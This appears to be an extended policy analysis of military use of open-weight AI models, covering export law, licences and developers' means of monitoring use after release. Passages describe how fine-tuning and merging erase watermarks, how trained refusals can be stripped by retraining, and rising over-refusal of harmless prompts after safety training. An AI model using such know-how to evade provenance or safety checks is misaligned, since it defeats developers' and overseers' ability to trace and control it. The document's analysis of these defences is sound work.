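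The Japanese ministry presumably wants the radar version. If the State Department approves the export, Japan would normally still need its permission to pass the model to another country, such as the Philippines. Giving a Japanese employee in Virginia access to the technical data also counts as an export. If the request had come from Britain or Australia, the contractor might not have needed a licence, because since 2024 ITAR has exempted many transfers among approved organisations in those two countries and the United States.

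Japan could also download Muse Glimmer and fine-tune it on its own radar records without American permission, as long as no Americans helped. Allies with good engineers therefore have a reason to start from the public weights, because they would own the resulting model and the US government wouldn't control its later transfers. Other allies would have to use the contractor's version or hire its staff, on the State Department's terms.

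If the contractor had started from Llama, it would have needed Meta's permission as well as the State Department's. A State Department licence would not have lifted the ban in Meta's policy, which specifically mentions ITAR, although Meta's exception has covered Japan since September 2025.

### China's draft and Europe's rules

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports.

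This implies that a Chinese developer planning to publish a new model that uses a listed technology may have to get a licence first, though an easier one than usual. An American developer can publish a model without asking permission, and publishing the weights takes them outside the EAR. If China adopts the draft and regulators apply it that way, they could stop the release of a future DeepSeek or Qwen model before anyone abroad had a copy. Weights already published under the MIT and Apache licences would remain available to foreign armies.

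The two governments also differ on hosted models. The Chinese draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A Chinese company would therefore need permission to install such a model on a foreign defence ministry's own computers, but not to let the ministry use it over the internet. Commerce treated this kind of access as an export in its June letter to Anthropic.

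The Chinese ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's October 2026 article *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

The European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation is close to the American approach. Its control list does not apply to technology or software "in the public domain", meaning made available without restrictions on further dissemination. Under this definition, copyright restrictions do not take something out of the public domain. This helps European developers that publish under custom licences, but a licence's ban on supplying armies might be a contractual restriction rather than a copyright one, especially if copyright doesn't cover weights at all. Member states license arms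 exports themselves, so if Mistral privately fine-tuned a model for a French weapon, French arms-export law would govern whether it could sell that version abroad.

### How licences and trade law fit together

Llama 3.2 users must obey "applicable laws and regulations (including trade compliance laws and regulations)" as well as Meta's usage policy. Muse Glimmer and gpt-oss have no military ban, but their accompanying documents prohibit unlawful use. The Apache and MIT licences don't mention trade law, but export law still applies to their users.

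Export law can still forbid some military uses after a developer drops its own ban on them. Apache 2.0 lets an American contractor turn Muse Glimmer into a targeting system for a foreign army, but ITAR requires the contractor to get the State Department's approval before delivering it. The State Department can seek criminal penalties or bar the contractor from future exports, which is a much greater threat than a lawsuit over a free model. This duty is narrower than Meta's old ban because it mainly concerns foreign recipients, so a contractor can build the same system for the US Army without an export licence.

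A trade clause in a licence lets the developer, as well as the government, act against illegal exports. If a Llama user exports a missile model illegally, Meta can end the licence and require the user to delete the weights, without waiting for prosecutors. The clause covers whatever trade law is in force, so a new export control would become a licence condition without Meta amending the licence.

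Licence clauses that require compliance with export law do little to keep published weights from a foreign army. The EAR generally don't apply to published weights, so a foreign laboratory that downloads them has usually broken no export control. After ChatBIT, for example, Meta relied on its usage policy. A company that publishes weights worldwide but forbids armies to use them must rely on its policy alone to impose a limit that export law does not, and governments have more power to impose such a limit.

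### Should governments control open weights?

The case for control starts with the fact that a release can't be undone, which *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) emphasises. If a model would give a hostile army something valuable, it has to be stopped before publication, but the published exclusion lets the developer publish it. Cremean (2026), in a law-journal article on AI and the export-control statute, makes the broader point that adversaries can use AI created in the United States to advance their military power.

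Under the Diffusion Rule, BIS required a licence to send some closed weights to a company in Brazil because it considered them so sensitive. A developer could have published the same weights to the whole world, including the Chinese armed forces, without a licence. BIS could reply that developers rarely publish their best models because they sell access to them, which was true in January 2025. But the rule stops working if those commercial interests change, and Meta published its most advanced model on the market in October 2026.

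Opponents of such controls argue that other countries' models would replace American ones. According to an essay in Just Security, ending American open-weight development would probably not slow China, and would lead governments, universities and start-ups around the world to build on Chinese models instead. The PLA's turn to DeepSeek and Qwen supports this argument for now. The argument would weaken if American open models pulled well ahead, or if China began holding back its own best open models, as its draft might allow.

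Another Just Security essay argues that a control would end open access by making developers verify who their users are, and would do little about misuse inside the United States. Export law is not meant to deal with domestic misuse, so the second objection shows only that the government would need other laws too. The first is more serious, because identity checks would mostly burden students and small companies, while an army could get a copy through a front company or a file-sharing network. To be effective, a control would therefore have to prevent a model from being published, which is a much bigger step than licensing its export.

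Supporters of open weights also point to defence. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that a mix of open and closed models lets defensive AI tools spread widely, and that Washington should abandon export controls that fail to achieve their aims. Open models help adversaries, but they also help allied armies and the companies that protect power grids. This argument depends on the balance of gains, which could differ for a model that is unusually good at attack.

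The American constitution is a further obstacle. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections regardless. Courts are usually suspicious of rules that require government permission to publish. The argument against treating weights as speech is that nobody reads them and people use them to run a machine. In the 1990s, opposition from developers made it difficult for the government to sustain a similar argument about encryption code.

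NTIA proposed a test that takes account of several of these arguments. It said the government should consider how much risk open weights add beyond that of closed models, other technologies such as search engines, and the open models people already have. The added risk to national security is small for a model no better than Qwen but could be large for one far ahead of anything available. NTIA acknowledged that the evidence for restricting a model might appear only after its release. The test therefore works only if someone examines the model beforehand.

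Requiring developers to examine and reduce risks before release would be a smaller step than an export ban. Tech Policy Press argues for this, calling a ban on open models a terrible idea but saying their developers should not be exempt from risk requirements. For military use, it would probably be better to test the strongest models before publication, and let a government block the rare one that would give a foreign army a real advantage, than to license every release. The published exclusion would still cover almost all open models, and a government would decide on the exceptions instead of leaving them to company usage policies.

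## What can a developer see or control after release?

Once someone has downloaded Llama, Meta can't see what they do with it. Meta says on its help page that it has no access to what people type into downloaded models, or to other companies' tools built on them. Unless users send such material to Meta or publish it, Meta "cannot access, view, or use your inputs or outputs". A developer that forbids military use therefore has to learn of a breach from somebody else or from public evidence. It can do this in several ways, all of which work much better against a careless company than against an army with a closed network.

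### One model in four places

A developer's control over a model depends on where the model runs, as Mistral Large 4 shows. On 6 October 2026, Mistral offered a public preview through its own service, where it could refuse requests or close accounts. It published the weights later that month. Once the weights are public, nobody can cut off access, Mistral's vice-president for science, Pierre Stock, said, according to Goodtech's *Mistral Large 4*. Stock meant this as a selling point, because the US government had shown in June that it could interrupt access to hosted American models.

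| Where Mistral Large 4 runs | What the system records | Who can read the records | Who can stop the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's own service | The account and its requests, unless the customer has negotiated otherwise | Mistral | Mistral |
| A cloud company's service | The same | The cloud company, and Mistral only if their contract provides for it | The cloud company, perhaps at Mistral's request |
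| A company's own servers | Whatever the company chooses | The company, and a court that orders it to hand them over | The company or a court |
| An air-gapped military network | Whatever the armed force requires | The force's own administrators and inspectors | Its commanders |

Even with full records, a developer may struggle to tell what a user is doing. An engineer who asks how to reduce vibration in a small aircraft's wing may work for a toy maker or a drone maker, and Mistral may learn more from the name on the account than from the question.

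A cloud company sees the requests sent to a model only if it runs the model as a service. If the customer rents machines and installs the weights itself, the cloud company normally sees only billing and processor use. Goodtech reports that the licence for Mistral Large 4 restricts companies that resell the model as a hosted service. To comply, a host may therefore need a contract with Mistral, which could use it to limit military customers or require reports about them. Meta has less influence of this kind over Llama. It names a dozen companies that host or distribute the model and notes that hosts may add their own terms.

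Even thorough audit records may never reach the developer if a model runs on an air-gapped network. For example, Palantir's version of Nemotron for government agencies keeps its audit functions inside the agency's own systems (Mitchell, 2026, *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies*).

### Checking people before they download

A developer can ask people who they are before they download the weights. Hugging Face lets publishers require a form before download, and they can approve requests automatically or review each one. Meta has used such a form for Llama, asking for details such as name, country and employer. The form gives Meta a list of people who accepted the ban on military use, which would be useful evidence if one of them broke it. But Meta can't tell from the form whether the answers are true, and a military officer can fill it in as a private citizen.

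A developer can keep stricter control by reviewing every request for the weights. NTIA describes arrangements that give vetted researchers, but not the general public, access to the weights. Meta released its first LLaMA model in roughly this way, and the weights leaked within weeks.

NTIA also describes staged release, in which a developer opens access gradually so that problems can appear before each new stage. It cites an estimate that substantial research into a model's social effects takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. Mistral's preview was at the short end of that range. Mistral says it spent the time on customer feedback and on further training, mainly in coding and cyber defence.

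People can avoid a developer's access form by getting the model from somewhere else. Unsloth's *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3.5-Bolt-74B-A9B-GGUF* offers a converted copy of an Nvidia model, with a one-line command that downloads and starts it. The licence allows this, and Nvidia has no part in the download. If Nvidia began checking the identity of everyone who downloads the model from its own page, Unsloth's copy would still be available to anyone.

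### Takedowns, reports and public records

Hosting platforms can remove a model without a court order. In 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from an abusive internet forum. GitHub told NTIA that even publicly posted material is obscure by default and spreads through platforms that help people find it. A takedown can therefore substantially reduce casual use. It does little against military engineers, who need only one copy, and it can't remove a version that a ministry has fine-tuned and never uploaded.

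Developers also invite the public to report breaches, and the Llama policies give an email address for doing so. Anyone reporting a breach must know about the use and be free to discuss it, as a contractor's employee, a losing bidder or a journalist might be. People who work on classified systems risk prosecution if they describe them to Meta. According to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, developers rarely disclose how they enforce their rules, so outsiders can't tell how often such reports arrive or what developers do about them.

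Some of Meta's terms make it easier to find users who follow the rules. Products built on Llama must carry the "Built with Llama" label, and anyone who uses a recent Llama model to train another model, and then distributes it, must begin the new model's name with "Llama". A web search would find many of these products, but mostly from companies that comply with the military ban, because a contractor breaking it has a strong reason to leave the label off.

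Searches of published papers, patents and tenders have exposed more military use than any technical method. Reuters and think-tank researchers ran most of these searches, and they found ChatBIT and the Chinese tenders for DeepSeek because the people involved had named the models. A developer could run the same searches, but it would need staff who read Chinese and know how armies buy software.

Announcements of American military use sometimes don't identify the model. *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (Scale AI, 1 December 2026) describes fine-tuning a small open-source model to write intelligence reports for a customer in the Department of War. Scale reports that the result outperforms systems built on leading models at less than 1% of the cost. It runs on devices that officers can carry into places without communications. Scale names neither the office nor the model, so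 the original developer could read the announcement without learning that its model was used.

### Watermarks in the text

If a model's output reaches the public, the developer may be able to recognise it by a watermark, a statistical pattern hidden in the choice of words. A company that hosts its model can add the watermark using software that runs alongside the model as it generates text. With published weights, the user controls that software and can leave the watermark out, so the developer has to build it into the weights.

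Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, do this by changing the last layer of the model. A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, *h*, and multiplies it by a table of weights, *U*, to give every token in its vocabulary a score. Tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. Before release, the developer adds a second table, Δ*W*, so that the scores become

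*Uh* + Δ*Wh*

The added table converts *h* into a form in which passages of similar meaning have similar numbers. It uses these numbers to select one of several secret lists of tokens, or often a blend of them, and raises the scores of the tokens selected. Because the selection depends on meaning, the table tends to favour the same tokens in a paraphrase as in the original. A reader notices nothing, but across a page the favoured tokens appear more often than they otherwise would.

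To check a text of *T* tokens, the developer compares how likely each token is under the marked model and under the unmarked original, and averages the logarithms of the ratios:

score = (1/*T*) × Σ log(*p*<sub>marked</sub> / *p*<sub>original</sub>)

Suppose each token in a 200-token report is typically 1.1 times as likely under the marked model as under the original. The score is only about 0.095, but these ratios multiply, so the whole report is 1.1<sup>200</sup>, or about 190 million, times as likely under the marked model.

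Bakshi and colleagues tested the method on two small, fairly old models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, using passages of 200 tokens. It caught at least 99% of marked passages while wrongly flagging 1% of unmarked ones. After another model paraphrased the text, the method still caught 91% of the passages from Llama and 79% of those from Mistral. Quantisation made almost no difference to detection.

Fine-tuning is a much bigger problem, and it is often the first thing a defence contractor does to a model. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) tested several earlier watermarks in Llama-2-7B by modifying the model in common ways and measuring what share of its passages could still be detected. The table shows the results for three watermarks, with the detector set to flag 5% of unmarked text by mistake. KGW-D trains the model to imitate a watermarked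 one, while Unremovable and GaussMark add random noise to parts of the model.

| Change to the marked model | KGW-D | Unremovable | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Stored at 4-bit precision (NF4) | 98% | 99% | 97% |
| Merged half-and-half with the unmarked model | 50% | 93% | 68% |
| Fully fine-tuned on maths problems, 2,500 steps | 55% | 51% | 66% |
| Fully fine-tuned on general web text, 500 steps | 35% | 24% | 48% |
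| Fully fine-tuned on general web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 23% | 29% |

Gloaguen and colleagues also found that when someone fine-tunes a model on a subject, its watermark fades fastest in text on that subject. A model fine-tuned on military documents would therefore probably lose its watermark first in its military writing, where a developer looking for military use would need it. In tests on a small GPT-2 model, training on about nine billion tokens of watermarked text instead of 40 million raised detection after long fine-tuning on web text from 73% to 84%. Doing the same for a large modern model would be expensive.

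Newer watermarks last longer. After Llama was fine-tuned on instructions and answers, the OpenStamp watermark was still detectable in every news passage the model generated, but in only 70% of its answers to instructions. Further training on web text also weakened the watermark, though less than it weakened older ones. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) reports a watermark that survived every model-merging method tested.

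Even a durable watermark such as OpenStamp has limits. It works only if the developer keeps the model's original last layer secret, so Meta can't add it to a Llama model that is already public. Its detection score also has no fixed error rate, because the typical score for unmarked text depends on who or what wrote it. A developer that used the score to accuse a military contractor therefore couldn't say how likely the accusation was to be wrong.

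The main difficulty with watermarks is that a developer needs the model's output to check for one. An army that uses a model to rank targets or summarise intercepted messages keeps the output secret, and a list of coordinates is too short to carry much of a watermark anyway. But propaganda is meant for the public, so a watermark might help a developer show that a foreign army's fake news site used its model.

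### Fingerprints in the model

A fingerprint identifies the model rather than a piece of text. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) sorts fingerprinting methods by the access an investigator needs. Some require only asking the model questions, others require running the model and reading its internal activity, and a third group requires the weight file itself. The paper's own method, which is in the third group, calculates a signature from the weights without extra training. This signature stays similar in models derived from the same source and differs clearly in unrelated ones.

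Fingerprints checked by querying a model used to rely on a secret, unusual input, or trigger. The developer trained the model to give a set reply to the trigger, and later tried the trigger on a suspect model. Fine-tuning can erase this trained response. *iSeal* (2025) addresses a different weakness by tying the trigger to a secret key, so that someone who has taken the model can't guess the trigger and train it out.

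*From Bits to Beliefs* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to encode an owner's signature in a model's answers to many ordinary yes-or-no questions. Because the signature is spread across many answers, the owner can still recover it after some have changed. In tests on three open-weight models, it survived fine-tuning, merging, lower precision and changes to the instructions a host gives the model.

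Fingerprints have a better record than the watermarks, which makes them useful against a contractor that sells a product anyone can try. If a Texas company offers a planning assistant with a public demonstration, Meta could query it to find out whether it is Llama under another name. A developer can't query a tool on a closed military network. To check for a fingerprint in the weights, it would have to obtain the model file, perhaps through a lawsuit, a leak, or a computer recovered from a crashed drone.

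A fingerprint also shows only where a model came from. A match with gpt-oss would not help OpenAI identify a breach, because Apache 2.0 allows military use. The method is most useful to developers whose licences ban military use, such as MiniMax.

### Refusals trained into the model

A developer can also train a model to decline certain requests, and this limit remains in the downloaded model. Klyman distinguishes acceptable-use policies, which govern users, from model behaviour policies, which govern what the model will do. Developers often use the second to support the first. Meta trained Llama 2 not to assist with crime or hateful or harmful activities, and not to give unqualified advice. These limits correspond to parts of its usage policy. The examples Klyman quotes do not include military use, which is understandable because a model cannot determine whether someone asking about supply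 routes works for a military.

A model's refusals matter more on an air-gapped network than on a hosted service, because the developer has no filter between the user and the model. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) gives the example of an analyst at a defence agency who asks a model to summarise public reports about an accident at a chemical plant. The analyst then asks how to cause one, calling it a training exercise. The model itself has to answer the first request and decline the second.

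Scale trained Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning to do this better and measured the result with FORTRESS, its own benchmark. FORTRESS tests a model with 500 dangerous prompts and 500 harmless ones that look similar. A lower risk score means the model gave less help with the dangerous prompts. With the model's step-by-step reasoning switched on, training cut the score from 25.8 to 15.3. With reasoning off, it cut the score from 56.4 to 38.1. An officer who switches off the trained model's reasoning to get faster answers is therefore using a riskier model than the untrained one with reasoning on.

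The first stage of training reduced the risk score to 20.8 without making the model refuse more harmless requests. Later stages reduced the score further, but the share of FORTRESS's 500 harmless prompts that the model refused rose from 8.0% to 12.5%. Most companies could tolerate this, but an intelligence analyst whose ordinary work looks alarming would often have harmless requests refused. Accuracy on graduate-level science questions did not fall in Scale's tests.

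Scale trained a second model, Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, to decline requests to score or sort people by traits such as religion or national origin. Scale wrote 260 such requests, each paired with a lawful version of the same task. The share that Bolt declined rose from 8% to 59%, and it still completed 99.8% of the lawful versions. It declined 54% of such requests in tenant screening and enforcement, two areas that Scale had left out of the training. The training took the equivalent of 27 hours on one graphics processor and cost about $186. An agency worried about its own staff misusing a model for surveillance could afford to do the same.

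These results are encouraging, but Scale designed the benchmark, wrote much of the training material and sells the service. A model may improve more on its trainer's test than on requests nobody anticipated. After training, Bolt still complied with about two in five of the profiling requests.

Mistral reports that Mistral Large 4 refuses an average of 96.6% of malicious cyber requests from the public benchmarks JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm, the highest rate it measured among open models. By Mistral's measurements, Moonshot's Kimi K3 refused 94%, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 87%, Google's Gemma 4 84% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 51%. Mistral says its model still handles legitimate defensive work without unnecessary refusals. About one malicious request in 29 got through, so refusals won't stop someone for long if they can keep trying on a private machine where nobody monitors the attempts.

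Mistral's figure also covers only cyber attacks, so it doesn't show how the model responds to an officer who wants help planning an artillery strike. Mistral supplies France's armed forces, so it has little reason to train the model to refuse. The release quotes Booz Allen, a large American defence contractor, which liked being able to adapt the model to its "mission needs".

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute notes that the institute's evaluations of recent open-weight models met little resistance from safeguards, though DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused. People who have the weights can often remove a model's refusals easily by retraining it. Refusals are therefore a weak way for a developer to impose its wishes on an army that disagrees, though they are useful to a customer who wants them, such as an agency that doesn't want its analysts to get instructions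 for a chemical attack.

### Audit clauses, and what suppliers of closed models see

A contract can give the developer rights that it could not enforce against strangers through a public licence. The customer could agree to keep records of how it uses the model, send the developer summaries, or let an inspector with a security clearance read the logs. The developer also knows who its customer is, which is a considerable advantage over a developer that has only published its weights.

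Trump's June memorandum wouldn't necessarily prevent audit clauses, since reading a log doesn't let a supplier block or change anything. But defence officials said that arguing with Anthropic over individual uses, before or after the fact, was unworkable, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*. They would probably see audit reports as part of the same problem, since a supplier could use them to start an argument. An open-weight developer also has little bargaining power, because a ministry that dislikes the audit clause can download a model under Apache 2.0 and hire a different company to install it.

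Suppliers of closed models have claimed to see more of how their models are used. While Anthropic and the Pentagon were still negotiating, one of Axios's anonymous sources said that the "whole game" was to build safe infrastructure and then oversee how the military used a model. The same source doubted that Anthropic could see enough of the Pentagon's operations to be comfortable with every use of Claude. Another said that Anthropic had visibility and was confident that the department was following its policies.

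The court record supports the sceptic. The government was trying to show that Anthropic had too much access, yet it offered Judge Lin no evidence that the company could see what users typed into Claude on the classified system. Anthropic had reason during the negotiations to show that it could hold the department to its limits, but in court it had reason to show that it couldn't interfere. Anthropic's sworn evidence, which the government failed to rebut, should count for more than an anonymous assurance.

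The source's confidence may still have had some basis. Anthropic knew its customer, helped test each new model before it went into service, and worked through Palantir, whose staff were closer to the users. A company can learn a good deal that way about how a customer generally uses its product, but much less about a particular raid. The Pentagon complained that an Anthropic executive had raised concerns after the operation against Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Axios reports that Anthropic denies this. If the Pentagon is right, the executive asked because the company had no log to consult.

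When a closed model is installed on the customer's own system, as Claude was, its developer can see about as little of its daily use as the developer of a downloaded model can. OpenAI may see more than Anthropic did, because it keeps the models it supplies for classified work in the cloud.

### Which military uses are likely to come to light

Developers are most likely to notice military use on their own servers. If an officer signs up for Mistral's service with an official address and pastes in a field manual, Mistral has a record it can check. If a small drone company rents a model hosted by a cloud company, the cloud company has a similar record, but it may have no reason to check unless its contract with the developer forbids such customers.

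Journalists and researchers are most likely to notice military projects that go out to public tender or whose makers want credit or funding. The developer usually learns of these uses from the news. This evidence covers armies with public tenders and researchers who need publications much better than it covers secret units, so it can make Chinese military use look more common than use by a country that publishes nothing.

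A contractor that sells a product openly faces more scrutiny than its military customer. Rivals and former employees may report it, but the person most likely to discover that its system uses a banned model is a lawyer checking the company before a sale or merger, months or years after the engineers chose the model. The lawyer may ask which model the system uses, and a fingerprint could then confirm the answer.

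A developer might be able to tell from the text that propaganda was written with its watermarked model, if it suspects its model was used and the watermark has survived. So far, researchers have shown this only in laboratories, on small models.

Developers are least likely to learn about the uses that worry critics most, such as choosing targets or guiding a weapon. These uses tend to involve closed networks and privately fine-tuned models, and their output is secret. The people able to notice them are the armed force's own operators, inspectors and lawyers, and any legislators or judges with the power to demand its records, though they may never have seen the developer's licence.
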